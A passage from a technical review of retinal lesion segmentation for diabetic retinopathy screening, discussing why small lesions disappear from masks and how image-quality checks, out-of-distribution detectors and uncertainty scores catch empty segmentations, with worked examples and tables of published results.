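where $\pi$ is the share of pixels that belong to the lesion type, $p$ is the probability that a well-calibrated network assigns to the pixel, and $L$ is how many times likelier the pixel's appearance is in a lesion than in healthy tissue. If one pixel in a thousand belongs to a microaneurysm, a pixel reaches a probability of 0.5 only when $L$ is 999. With a threshold of 0.01, an $L$ of about 10 is enough. Blur makes lesions look more like their surroundings, so $L$ falls towards 1 and the output drifts back to one in a thousand.

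Microaneurysms are hard to segment. *Microaneurysm segmentation in early diabetic retinopathy* describes them as typically less than 125 micrometres across and similar in colour to the surrounding tissue. To compensate, it segments small patches of the photograph, in which a lesion takes up a larger share of the pixels. Uddin and colleagues instead adjusted the training measure for each lesion type. For cotton-wool spots, the rarest type, they phased in the additional terms so that these would not dominate before the network had marked anything.

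Shrinking the image can also make small lesions hard to detect. The photographs in IDRiD, an Indian collection, are 4,288 pixels wide, while many networks take images of 512 or 1,024 pixels. At 512 pixels, according to Uddin and colleagues, a microaneurysm is only 2 to 3 pixels across. *Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured lesions outlined by experts in three collections, after resizing the photographs to a width of 1,280 pixels. In DDR, a public collection, the median microaneurysm covered 12 pixels, which would be about 2 pixels at a width of 512. The paper left mild cases out of the part of training that rewards a response to lesions, because its network might not resolve such small dots.

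When Uddin and colleagues raised the input of their screening network from 512 to 768 pixels, it passed on 64.5% of mild cases instead of 52.8%, with the same total number of images passed on. A group of seven networks passed on only 53.4%. Uddin and colleagues had also stopped using training distortions that erase small dots, so the higher resolution may not explain the whole gain. The original camera also matters. The photographs in the Daphne study ranged from 3,888 pixels wide in Mongolia to 768 in the UK. If both cameras covered the same area of retina, a microaneurysm 10 pixels wide in a Mongolian photograph would be about 2 pixels wide in a British one.

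Many pipelines then normalise the contrast to make photographs from different cameras look alike. A common method subtracts the image's mean brightness from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation. If a microaneurysm is 10 grey levels darker than its surroundings and the standard deviation is 40, the difference after normalisation is 0.25. If a bright reflection elsewhere doubles the standard deviation, the difference shrinks to 0.125, although the lesion is unchanged. Methods that adjust each part of the image separately avoid this problem, but in a dark region they can amplify noise until it resembles small lesions.

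This is inferred from how the methods work, and there is little direct evidence for it. *Luminosity-Adaptive Contrast Enhancement Using CLAHE for Retinal Fundus Images* (2026) tuned a local method on one collection and applied it unchanged to two others. A score for how well the image keeps its structure fell from 0.91 on the first collection to 0.89 and 0.87 on the others, and was lowest for photographs of children taken with a hand-held camera. The drops are small, but the score covers the whole image, so losing a microaneurysm would barely change it.

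Zhang and colleagues did find an error in a different preparation step, in which software uses brightness to decide which part of the picture is retina. In one experiment, they trained their network on photographs in which a white marker in the black corner was correlated with the severity of the disease. The software wrongly classified the marker as retina, and adding it changed the predicted grade of 59% of the test photographs in one collection and 77% in another. When the software kept only the largest connected bright region, adding the marker changed the same network's grade for 0.3% of the photographs in each collection.

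Even if a lesion remains visible after preparation, its score must pass a threshold, which developers choose to suit the scores on their own validation images. Another camera may lower all the scores, so that lesions still score higher than healthy tissue but fall below the threshold. Lux, Berger and colleagues observed this with networks that classify whole scans (*Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, 2025). The scans came from optical coherence tomography angiography (OCTA), which shows blood flow in the smallest vessels of the retina. They trained the networks on scans from one source and tested them on 189 public scans made with different equipment, 29 of them from eyes with retinopathy.

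One of the networks, ResNet18, gave a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one in 92% of pairs. Yet judging by its published accuracy figures, it detected only 5 of the 29 diseased eyes. Lux and colleagues conclude that the threshold did not carry over to the new scans. The thresholds that a segmentation network applies to pixels could fail in the same way, leaving the mask empty even though the network still scores lesion pixels higher than healthy ones.

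Clean-up is the last step at which a lesion can disappear. In images 1,024 pixels wide, the median microaneurysm in DDR covers about 8 pixels, so ExplainDR's 10-pixel filter would delete more than half of DDR's microaneurysms even from a perfect mask. In FGADR, the median is about 50 pixels, so the filter would do much less harm. Part of this difference probably comes from how generously the annotators drew their outlines, so a filter tuned on one collection can be wrong for another. The filter also makes the threshold problem worse, because the marked region shrinks before it vanishes when scores fall, and the filter removes what is left.

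### Training for new cameras and sites

Developers can try to prevent these losses by training the network to generalize to new images. They usually test this by training on photographs from some collections and evaluating on another. Most work from 2025 and 2026 applies this approach to grading and does not measure how many lesions a segmentation network finds.

*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a grading network rely on lesions instead of chance features of the training images. The method compares healthy photographs that have lesions pasted in with others that have healthy patches pasted in, to find which of the network's internal features represent lesions. A training penalty then steers the network towards those features. The paper reports better detection of retinopathy on unfamiliar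 photographs.

*Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) combines an image classifier with a second classifier that uses detected lesions and vessel measurements. It reports accuracy gains of up to 5.2% on unfamiliar image collections. The simplest version returns the answer of whichever classifier is more confident. This could fail when the segmentation misses lesions that are present, because a confident "no disease" from the second classifier would override an image classifier that had detected signs of disease.

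The gains reported for such methods are not always reproduced. *AdvBlur* (2025) blurs photographs until the vessels and lesions are gone, and uses the remaining background to teach a network what to ignore. The paper reports better accuracy across camera types. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description and evaluated it on six collections, each time training on five and testing on the sixth. Its average agreement with the true grades was 0.708 (1 is perfect), against 0.710 for an ordinary classifier. A faulty reconstruction could explain this result, but the result is still a reason to wait for independent tests before relying on a published gain.

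Zhang and colleagues' own system is the closest to a segment-then-classify pipeline. It learns fourteen visual patterns that appear in diseased eyes, measures how strongly each is present in a photograph, and computes the grade from those fourteen numbers alone. For robustness, one copy of the network receives a clean photograph and another receives the same photograph with blur, noise or reduced resolution. Training pushes the second copy to produce the same features as the first wherever the first responds to a lesion. The team then degraded photographs from three collections not used in training.

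| System | Agreement on original photographs | Change under blur | Change at half resolution | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.648 | −0.053 | −0.059 | −0.065 |
| Lesion patterns without robustness training | 0.690 | −0.081 | −0.082 | −0.056 |
| Lesion patterns with robustness training | 0.704 | −0.004 | −0.003 | −0.036 |

Without the extra training, the system that graded from lesion patterns lost more agreement under blur than the ordinary classifier did, probably because it had no other information to use when the lesions faded. With the training, the loss almost disappeared. This is the best evidence here that training can make a system robust, but the test used the same kinds of damage as the training, and these did not include uneven lighting, cataracts or glare. The system also never applies a threshold to the fourteen numbers, so it avoids one of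 the steps at which a pipeline loses weak lesions.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the patterns responded to real microaneurysms in collections the network had not seen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.859 for IDRiD, 0.852 for DDR and 0.532 for FGADR. They attribute part of the low FGADR score to that collection's coarser outlines. The score rose to 0.723 when they also accepted responses close to an outlined lesion. Even so, a network that finds small lesions well at two sites may do much worse at a third.

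*Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) found that blur reduced grading agreement only slightly, from 0.861 to 0.842. The blur had a standard deviation of 1 pixel, so this is weak evidence about photographs that are badly out of focus.

Another approach is to train on more collections. *Multi-Style Conversion for Semantic Segmentation of Lesions in Fundus Images* (Playout, Duval and colleagues, 2024) trained one segmentation network on five collections whose annotators differed greatly in how many lesions they outlined and how large they drew them. The network identified which collection a photograph came from by its appearance and marked lesions in that collection's style, although the team had expected the styles to clash. If a photograph from a new clinic happened to have colours like those of a collection whose annotators outlined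 few lesions, the network might apply that style and so also produce an empty mask for a diseased eye. Playout and colleagues did not test for this.

Uddin and colleagues' screening network classed all 21 healthy test photographs from FGADR as diseased, although its training data included photographs from that collection. Most FGADR photographs show disease, so the network may have similarly learned to associate the look of the collection with retinopathy. If a collection contained mostly healthy eyes, a network could learn to associate its look with the absence of disease.

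Even vessels, which are much larger than microaneurysms, are difficult to segment in unfamiliar images. *DGSSA* (2025) cites evidence that accuracy drops quickly on new collections. It argues that varying the colours and contrast of the training images is not enough, because vessel shape also differs between populations. The method therefore varies vessel shape as well as colour and contrast.

None of these studies measures what share of lesions a segmentation network finds under blur, poor lighting or a new camera, or how often it returns an empty mask for a diseased eye. The fall in $s$ from 0.405 to 0.05 in the example above therefore remains a guess. Grading agreement can't replace these measurements, because a fall of 0.05 in agreement could mean that many eyes moved by one grade or that a few severely diseased eyes were graded as healthy.

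### How small changes in a scan affect a vessel graph

Lux and colleagues followed image changes through every step of a pipeline, which few studies do. Their system segments the vessels in an OCTA scan and turns them into a graph. The nodes are the stretches of vessel between branching points, the gaps between the smallest vessels, and the vessel-free zone at the centre of the retina. A small neural network then classifies the scan as showing no retinopathy, non-proliferative retinopathy or proliferative retinopathy.

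On the public scans, ResNet18 recognised 5 of 29 diseased eyes. The graph system recognised 23 of them and wrongly flagged one of 160 healthy eyes as diseased, going by its published scores. So a pipeline that grades from a segmentation can handle scans from new equipment better than a network that works on the raw scan.

To test the system's stability, the team scanned 30 healthy eyes five times each and noted how the repeats differed. They then made five altered copies of every scan in their main collection, with similar small changes in position, brightness, contrast, noise and signal strength. A fifth of the copies also had a patch of weak signal. The team also added altered scans to the training data, then compared the system's results on the copies and the originals.

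| | No retinopathy | Non-proliferative | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score between vessel masks | 0.968 | 0.964 | 0.961 |
| Variation in the number of vessel segments | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Copies given the same stage as the original | 91.6% | 82.9% | 90.6% |

The masks barely changed, yet 9.4% of all copies got a different stage, nearly always an adjacent one. Among proliferative eyes, 1.9% of the copies moved by two stages, the distance between "proliferative" and "no retinopathy". The masks and the vessel counts were also least stable in the most diseased eyes. A high Dice score between two masks of the same eye therefore doesn't guarantee that they will lead to the same diagnosis.

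Segmentation errors should damage a lesion list more than this graph. An average scan has about 4,400 vessel segments, so if the segmentation misses 2% of them, the grading network still receives over 4,300. But an eye with mild retinopathy may have only one microaneurysm, and if the segmentation misses it, the list is empty.

The vessel graph can also lose signs of disease. An expert marked the abnormal vessels in 11 eyes, and only 82.3% of these annotations overlapped with the segmented vessels, so the graph could not represent the rest. Lux and colleagues point out that a doctor can trace any node that influenced the result back to the scan and check whether it is real. This helps doctors catch the false vessels that some scanning artefacts produce, but a vessel the segmentation missed has no node to trace.

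Lux and colleagues regard their stability figures as an upper bound. The repeat scans came from 15 healthy people with an average age of 30, and one operator took each person's five scans in a single session on the same device. The main collection contained no badly flawed scans either, because the operators had removed those that had strong artefacts and that the scanner had rated as low quality.

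## Checking the image before accepting the result

A pipeline can automate the kind of quality check that Lux and colleagues' operators made. It first tests whether it can read the image. If the image passes and the pipeline finds no lesions, it reports "no disease". If the image fails, it withholds the result.

The main strength of this approach is that the test doesn't need the mask, so it can detect a blurred photograph even when the network marks no lesions. Tests that depend on the mask can fail when it is empty. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) computed one score by averaging the network's uncertainty over the area it had marked. An empty mask has no such area, so they gave these scans a score of 0, which counts them as familiar.

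Some checks, called image-quality classifiers, estimate whether a person could read the image. Others, called out-of-distribution detectors, compare the image with the training data.

### Learning quality from human ratings

An image-quality classifier is a neural network that learns from photographs that people have rated. Uddin and colleagues' "ungradable" output is one example. Many researchers use the ratings in a collection called EyeQ. According to *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces* (2019), two experts checked photographs from EyePACS, a large collection taken with many kinds of camera, for blur, uneven lighting, low contrast and artefacts. A "good" photograph has none of these defects and shows every sign of retinopathy clearly. A "reject" is too poor for even an ophthalmologist to make a full and reliable diagnosis, or it doesn't show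 the optic disc or the centre of the retina. The remaining photographs are "usable". *Diagnostic Quality Assessment of Fundus Photographs* (2023) reports 16,818 good, 6,434 usable and 5,540 rejected photographs, a rejection rate of 19%.

A usable photograph can still hide a lesion. *Diagnostic Quality Assessment of Fundus Photographs* allows defects to affect up to 20% of the retina in view in a usable photograph. If an eye has one microaneurysm that is equally likely to lie anywhere in view, the chance that it lies in the defective part is up to one in five. Some photographs that pass the check will therefore still produce false empties.

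Other collections use similar criteria. *Acquire Precise and Comparable Fundus Image Quality Score* (2024) presents 2,246 photographs from two makes of camera and gives each photograph a class and a score from 0 to 100. The defects include blur, haze, uneven lighting and darkness. In *FundaQ-8*, Lee, Asnir and Wong (2025) trained a network on 1,800 photographs scored on eight criteria, such as how much of the retina is in view. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025) lists several collections that only label images as good or bad.

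These classifiers' ratings can closely match those of human raters. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) cites one that scored about 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It adds that such networks often can't identify which defect caused a low score. The cause matters in a clinic because retaking the photograph can fix poor focus but not a cataract.

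All these ratings describe how clearly a photograph shows the retina, so a classifier trained on them can pass an image that is unfamiliar to the segmentation model. By EyeQ's definitions, a sharp, evenly lit photograph from a new camera is "good", and so is a sharp photograph of an eye whose only abnormalities are laser scars. This conclusion comes from the definitions, not from an experiment. The classifier might still rate the new camera's photographs wrongly, because they may differ from its own training images.

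Photographs that fail the check need attention, because poor quality often accompanies disease and discarding them would exclude the patients most likely to need a doctor. *CalibCause* (Sulman, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from an earlier grading system, QGDR, on the share of photographs with referable disease (grade 2 or higher). As quality fell, this share rose from 17.4% to 27.8% in EyeQ and from 28.6% to 81.9% in DDR. If, for example, an empty lesion set is half as likely for an eye with referable disease as for an eye without it, a photograph from the worst-quality group in DDR still has a 69% probability of referable disease after an empty result.

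Sulman and colleagues tried to use image quality as an input to grading instead of a reason to reject the image. Their system measures quality and then divides the work among three specialised sub-networks. In the version that learned quality without human ratings, the weight of the sub-network for severe disease was almost uncorrelated with quality (−0.02). On datasets left out of training, this version's average agreement with the true grades was 0.741, compared with 0.743 for an ordinary network.

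### Measuring the distance to the training images

An out-of-distribution detector needs no quality ratings. A common type uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of numbers is compared with a reference group. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, applied it to a segmentation network they had already trained, in four steps:

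1. Run the training scans through the network in overlapping blocks. For each block, record the features from the middle of the network and average neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ of these features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. For each block of a new scan, with features $z$, compute the distance
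$$D(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu),$$
and average the results over the scan.
4. Choose a threshold that 95% of the training scans stay below, and reject any new scan above it.

Many textbooks take the square root of $D$, which doesn't change the order of single distances.

A case with two features shows why the covariance matters. Suppose each feature has a variance of 4 over the training images, and that the two usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 3. Then

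$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{7}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Image A is above the mean by 3 on both features, so its distance is (36 − 54 + 36)/7, or about 2.6. Image B is above the mean by 3 on one feature and below it by 3 on the other, so its distance is (36 + 54 + 36)/7, or 18. If the training features follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 95% of familiar images have a distance below 6.0. The detector accepts A and rejects B, although both are the same straight-line distance from the mean. B is unusual because one feature is above the mean while the other is below it, which rarely happens in the training images.

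None of these steps uses the mask, but they need features that capture what makes an image unusual, which depends partly on the layer the features come from. González and colleagues separated familiar from unfamiliar scans with a score of 0.96 using features from the middle of the network, but scored 0.50, the same as chance, using features from the last layers, just before the mask.

### The Covid-19 studies and what followed

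Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021) first tested the distance check in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*. They trained a standard segmentation network on 160 chest CT scans from a public competition, then tested it on 120 scans from three other sources, which it segmented much less accurately. The distance check let through 5% of these 120 scans (6 scans), while a method that measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random let through 18%. All the scans that passed the distance check, including those from the training source, had an average Dice score of 0.744, about what the network achieved on scans from the training source alone. The threshold had little support because it came from only four validation scans.

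In 2022, González and colleagues set the threshold on the 160 training scans and tried more kinds of unfamiliar scan.

| Unfamiliar scans | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Chest scans from two other collections | 4% |
| Covid-19 patients at the team's own hospital | 14% |
| Patients there with other lung conditions | 18% |
| Competition scans, artificially shifted, rotated or scaled | 24% |
| Competition scans with artificial artefacts | 45% |
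| Scans for spleen examinations | 7% |
| Scans for colon examinations | 0% |

The check worked best when the whole scan came from elsewhere and worst when the scan had artefacts such as blur and noise. Most of the bad segmentations it missed among scans with artefacts came from those that were only slightly altered. This is a concern for retinal photographs, where slight blur can hide a microaneurysm.

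The threshold was also less reliable on new scans. By definition, it should reject about one in twenty familiar scans, but going by the published error rates, it rejected about one in seven of those in the test set. With a different type of segmentation network, the best version of the check rejected every unfamiliar scan but also about three quarters of the familiar ones.

González and colleagues acknowledge that the check rejected many unfamiliar scans that the network had segmented well. It also accepted familiar scans segmented badly, for instance because the lesions were very small. The distances it measured were similar for the hospital's patients with and without Covid-19, although the segmentations were much worse for those without.

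Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, examined why distance can be a poor guide to failure. They segmented the prostate and the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in MRI scans from several hospitals. For the prostate, the average Dice score ranged from 0.18 at one hospital to 0.89 at another. When all the scans are pooled, a detector can do well just by identifying scans from the difficult hospitals. Joham and colleagues therefore also tested whether each detector's score ranked the scans within each hospital by how badly the segmentation had failed. They measured the extra segmentation error a clinic would accept by following that score instead of a perfect ranking.

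| Score, on prostate scans within one hospital | Extra error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Distance of whole-image features | 0.073 |
| Distance of features from the marked area | 0.040 |
| The same, with the mask drawn onto the image | 0.030 |
| Distance of the mask's shape | 0.028 |

Joham and colleagues explain that whole-image features capture "how a site looks, not whether the mask is correct". The same criticism applies to the Covid-19 studies, which mainly tested whether a scan came from another source.

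However, the improvement is hard to use when the lesion set is empty, because the better scores all use the mask, and an empty mask has no shape. The versions that use features from the marked area process only slices with more than 10 marked pixels, so they would have no slices to score. Joham and colleagues tested organs, which are always present, and they warn that lesions lack the consistent shape of organs.

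Two other papers change what the distance measures. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trains a small network to reconstruct the features of familiar images, then applies the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. It reports better detection than established methods on three types of medical image. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) segments tissue slides and compares features only with those of the predicted class. In a retina with an empty mask, that class would be healthy tissue everywhere, so this version could still give a distance.

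### Tests on thirteen kinds of unfamiliar scan

Vasiliuk and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of detectors for unfamiliar scans. One of their networks segmented lung nodules in chest CT scans, and another a benign tumour of the hearing nerve in brain MRI scans. They tested the detectors on thirteen kinds of unfamiliar scan, including scans from other scanners, scans of other patients or body parts, and scans with artificial damage. They set each detector's threshold to keep 95% of familiar scans and measured the share of unfamiliar scans that passed, which they call the false-positive rate. A detector that guesses at random would pass 95% of the unfamiliar scans.

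The best method not designed for segmentation passed 59% on average. Methods of this kind included measuring the disagreement between the networks of an ensemble. The best method designed for segmentation summarises the network's features for each scan and measures the distance to the most similar training scan. It passed 31%. Vasiliuk and colleagues then built a much simpler detector that ignores the network. It counts how many points in the scan have each level of brightness, compares these counts with those of the training scans, and passed 25%.

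The averages hide large differences between cases. The table includes the winner of an earlier competition, a network trained to detect artificial anomalies.

| Unfamiliar scans | Dice score (familiar → unfamiliar) | Passed: network features | Passed: anomaly network | Passed: brightness counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, other scanners | 0.50 → 0.18 | 89% | 73% | 88% |
| Brain MRI, other scanners | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0% | 15% | 0% |
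| Brain MRI, simulated patient movement | 0.92 → 0.91 | 58% | 73% | 0% |
| Brain MRI, artificial local damage | 0.92 → 0.57 | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Brain MRI, healthy people | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The network segmented chest CT scans from other scanners very badly, yet even the best detector accepted 73% of them. In brain MRI, a change of scanner had almost no effect on segmentation, but two of the three detectors rejected every scan from the other scanners. How unusual a scan looked therefore poorly predicted how badly the network would segment it.

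Scans of healthy brains are the closest case to an image with no lesions to find. Their Dice scores had a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.36, which is what 85% perfect scores and 15% zeros would give. The network probably returned a correct empty mask for about 85% of these people, yet several detectors rejected all the healthy scans. These scans also came from different scanners and lacked the contrast agent used in the training scans, so the absence of lesions was not the only difference from the training data. Vasiliuk and colleagues say that rejecting a correct prediction should count as an error.

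The training data may also have contributed, because it excluded every scan without a tumour. A detector fitted only to images of diseased patients can flag healthy images as unfamiliar. The same could happen with a retinal detector fitted to a collection such as FGADR, in which most eyes are diseased. A clinic that wants to confirm that an empty segmentation is correct therefore needs healthy eyes among its reference images.

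A count of the pixels at each brightness level would be easy to compute for retinal photographs and might reveal a new camera or a dark exposure, but not something as small as a missed microaneurysm.

### Learning which images are likely

A generative detector learns how probable different images are, given the training images, and rejects improbable ones. Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, built one for head CT scans after finding that networks for segmenting brain bleeds failed badly on unfamiliar scans. When the team gave the networks scans of other organs, any bleed they marked had to be false, yet their confidence in these false bleeds overlapped with their confidence in real ones on all three measures the team used. When the team dimmed head scans to a tenth or a hundredth of their original brightness, the networks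 tended to be more confident in false bleeds than in real ones.

The detector uses two further networks. One compresses each scan into 1,573 cells and assigns each cell one of 256 codes. The other is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it predicts each code $s_i$ from the codes before it. Adding up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities gives the score for the scan:

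$$\log p(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{1573} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

Giving all 256 codes the same probability every time would produce a score of −8,723. Ordinary head scans averaged −5,803, or a typical probability of 1 in 40 for each code. CT scans of the liver averaged −11,116, or about 1 in 1,200 for each code. The liver scans scored below the equal-probability level because the transformer gave most of the probability to codes typical of head scans.

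Graham and colleagues tested the detector on ten sets of scans that were not head CT, and it separated all ten perfectly from ordinary head scans. It was also perfect or nearly perfect on head scans with missing slices, a missing skull or altered brightness. Its performance was close to chance (0.5) on scans with faint noise (0.49) and scans flipped left to right (0.55), but these two changes did little harm to the segmentation. Rejecting every scan that the detector scored below −7,000 would have removed most of the scans with many false bleeds.

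This is good evidence that a detector can reject grossly unsuitable scans without using the mask. But Graham and colleagues measured segmentation failure by counting false bleeds, not missed ones, so it remains untested whether a low score also predicts an empty mask in a diseased patient. The study also doesn't show how the detector would score scans of healthy people, because every scan it was trained on contained a bleed.

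Generative detectors are known to sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Graham and colleagues reproduced this error with small pictures. A transformer trained on the raw pixels of clothing pictures gave handwritten digits a higher probability than clothing. The error disappeared when the team first compressed the pictures into codes. More recent work, such as *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps.

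### Adding a concept and watching the answer

A doctor can't tell from a high distance or a low probability what is unusual about an image. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAPS, a method that links the check to recognisable visual patterns. It works on networks that classify a whole image.

Chhetri and colleagues first train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the classifier's features as a combination of a few concepts from a large set. For each class $c$, they take the 20 concepts that are most active in its training images and combine them into one direction $v_c$. When a new image arrives with features $h$, the classifier predicts a class. The method then adds a little of that class's direction to the features and measures how much the class's score $\ell_c$ changes:

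$$\Delta \ell_c = \ell_c(h + \beta v_c) - \ell_c(h),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the push. A large change means that the image is unfamiliar.

This works because the classifier rescales its features before computing the score. In a simplified version with two features, the classifier rescales them to a length of 1, and the class direction is (1, 0). If an image's features are (5, 0), they already point in that direction. Adding (1, 0) gives (6, 0), which still rescales to (1, 0), so the score doesn't change. If the features are (0, 5), adding (1, 0) gives (1, 5), and the rescaled first feature rises from 0 to about 0.2. The classifier may have assigned both images to the same class, but only the first had the features that normally define it.

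One test used cross-sectional scans of the retina. The classifier learned from scans of healthy eyes and eyes with abnormal vessels growing under the retina. Chhetri and colleagues then tested whether CAPS would reject scans of eyes with diabetic swelling or drusen (small deposits under the retina), neither of which had appeared in training. The thresholds again kept 95% of familiar images.

| Images | Unfamiliar images that passed CAPS | Unfamiliar images that passed the Mahalanobis check |
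|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 24.8% | 28.5% |
| Tissue slides | 23.2% | 26.4% |
| Endoscopy | 55.4% | 40.7% |

The retinal test resembles a case where an eye has a disease the pipeline has no label for. CAPS caught about three quarters of such eyes, but its advantage over the older method was small, and it did clearly worse on endoscopy images. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this to the small number of endoscopy training images. They didn't test CAPS on a segmentation network, so a pipeline would need an adapted version.

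### Harmless differences and familiar-looking misses

The studies support the objections that these checks reject images for harmless differences and pass familiar-looking images in which the network has missed a lesion.

Detectors reject some images that could be segmented well, partly because researchers judge detectors by how well they recognise unfamiliar images. *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2023) proposes judging them instead by the expected drop in segmentation quality on new data. A detector would then be penalised only slightly for accepting brain scans from other scanners, but heavily for accepting chest scans from other scanners. This gives developers a better target, but they still need a detector that can tell harmless differences from harmful ones.

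A clinic can also change the reference images. Joham and colleagues point out that these can in principle be any images that the network segments well, not just the training images. A clinic with a new camera could first confirm that the segmentation works on its photographs and then add some to the reference set, so that the check no longer rejects the new camera's photographs for their colours. Joham and colleagues didn't test this. Any remaining harmless rejections take up a person's time but don't produce a wrong diagnosis.

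Changing the reference images doesn't help with familiar-looking images in which the network has missed a lesion. In the invented clinic from earlier, 306 of the 6,634 empty sets came from diseased eyes, 138 in familiar images and 168 in unfamiliar ones. Suppose a check passes 95% of the familiar images, and passes unfamiliar ones at the average rates that Vasiliuk and colleagues measured. Suppose also that, within each group, rejection is unrelated to whether the network missed a lesion.

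| Check | Unfamiliar images that pass | Empty sets sent to a person | False empties still reported as "no disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 306 |
| Best general method | 59% | 584 | 230 |
| Best method for segmentation | 31% | 780 | 183 |
| Brightness counts | 25% | 822 | 173 |
| Perfect on unfamiliar images | 0% | 997 | 131 |

Even an imperfect check is worthwhile in this example. The best segmentation method prevents 123 of the 306 wrong reports, and a person has to look at 12% of the empty sets. The 131 false empties in the last row remain because their images look normal.

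A stricter threshold is an inefficient way to find more diseased eyes. If the clinic rejected 20% of the familiar images instead of 5%, it would send another 890 empty sets to a person and find about 21 more diseased eyes. It would find just as many by choosing the same number of familiar images at random.

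## Using the segmentation network's own uncertainty

In the invented clinic, 131 false empties pass even a perfect image check. In these cases, the segmentation network may have given a lesion a probability just below the threshold, or missed a lesion that another network would have marked. Uncertainty methods look for such near misses so that the clinic can have a person look at the photograph instead of reporting "no disease".

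### Uncertainty about a single pixel

The simplest measure is the entropy of a pixel's lesion probability $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 0 bits when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5. A pixel with a probability of 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 has 0.011 bits. Computing entropy takes one run of one network.

A pixel can have low entropy and still be hard to judge. In the earlier example, blur pulled a lesion's probability down towards one in a thousand. At that probability, the entropy is about 0.011 bits, as low as for sharp, healthy tissue, so even in a badly blurred photograph, every pixel can appear almost certain to be healthy.

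Other methods compare several outputs for the same image. Dropout sampling runs one network many times, switching off a different random part each time. An ensemble runs several networks that started training from different random values or learned from different parts of the training data. Test-time augmentation runs one network on several versions of the image, such as mirrored copies, then reverses the change in each output.

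With several outputs, a program can separate disagreement from shared doubt. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the probabilities that $M$ networks give one pixel, and $\bar p$ their mean. The disagreement is

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

Suppose five networks give a lesion pixel probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.42, which has an entropy of 0.98 bits. The entropies of the individual predictions average 0.47 bits, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.51 bits. If all five networks give 0.42, the entropy of the mean is still 0.98 bits, but the disagreement is zero. With a threshold of 0.5 on the mean, the ensemble misses the pixel in both cases. The entropy of the mean would reveal both misses, but the disagreement would reveal only the first.

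### What an empty mask does to the score

To decide whether to accept a result, a clinic needs one number for the whole image. Many programs average the uncertainty over the region the network marked. An empty mask has no such region, so the programs have to assign it an arbitrary value, such as the 0 that Vasiliuk and colleagues used.

Averaging over the whole image avoids this problem but hides small lesions. For example, in an image of one million pixels, a network might assign a lesion probability of 0.001 to healthy tissue and 0.4 to the 50 pixels of a faint lesion. The entropy of the background adds up to about 11,400 bits and that of the lesion to about 49 bits, so the lesion raises the total by only 0.4%. A rise in the background probability from 0.001 to 0.001005 would have the same effect, and a small change in lighting could easily cause a larger rise.

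The pairwise Dice score compares the masks instead of the probabilities. It is the average Dice score over all pairs of masks $A_1, \dots, A_M$ from an ensemble or from dropout sampling:

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{a<b}\text{Dice}(A_a, A_b).$$

A low score means the networks disagree, which suggests a failure. But two empty masks give a score of 0/0, which a programmer would naturally count as 1 because the masks are identical.

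Suppose two of five networks mark a lesion, and their masks have a Dice score of 0.8 with each other. The six pairs of one marked and one empty mask score 0, and the three pairs of empty masks score 1 each. The average over all ten pairs is 3.8/10, or 0.38, which is low enough for the clinic to flag the image. If all five networks find nothing, every pair scores 1, so the average is 1 and the image passes. This happens whether the eye is healthy or all five networks missed every lesion in a diseased eye.

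Other conventions for empty pairs don't solve the problem. The table assumes a Dice score of 0.8 between the masks of any two networks that mark the lesion.

| Networks that mark the lesion | Empty pairs count as 1 | Empty pairs count as 0 | Empty pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | no score |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
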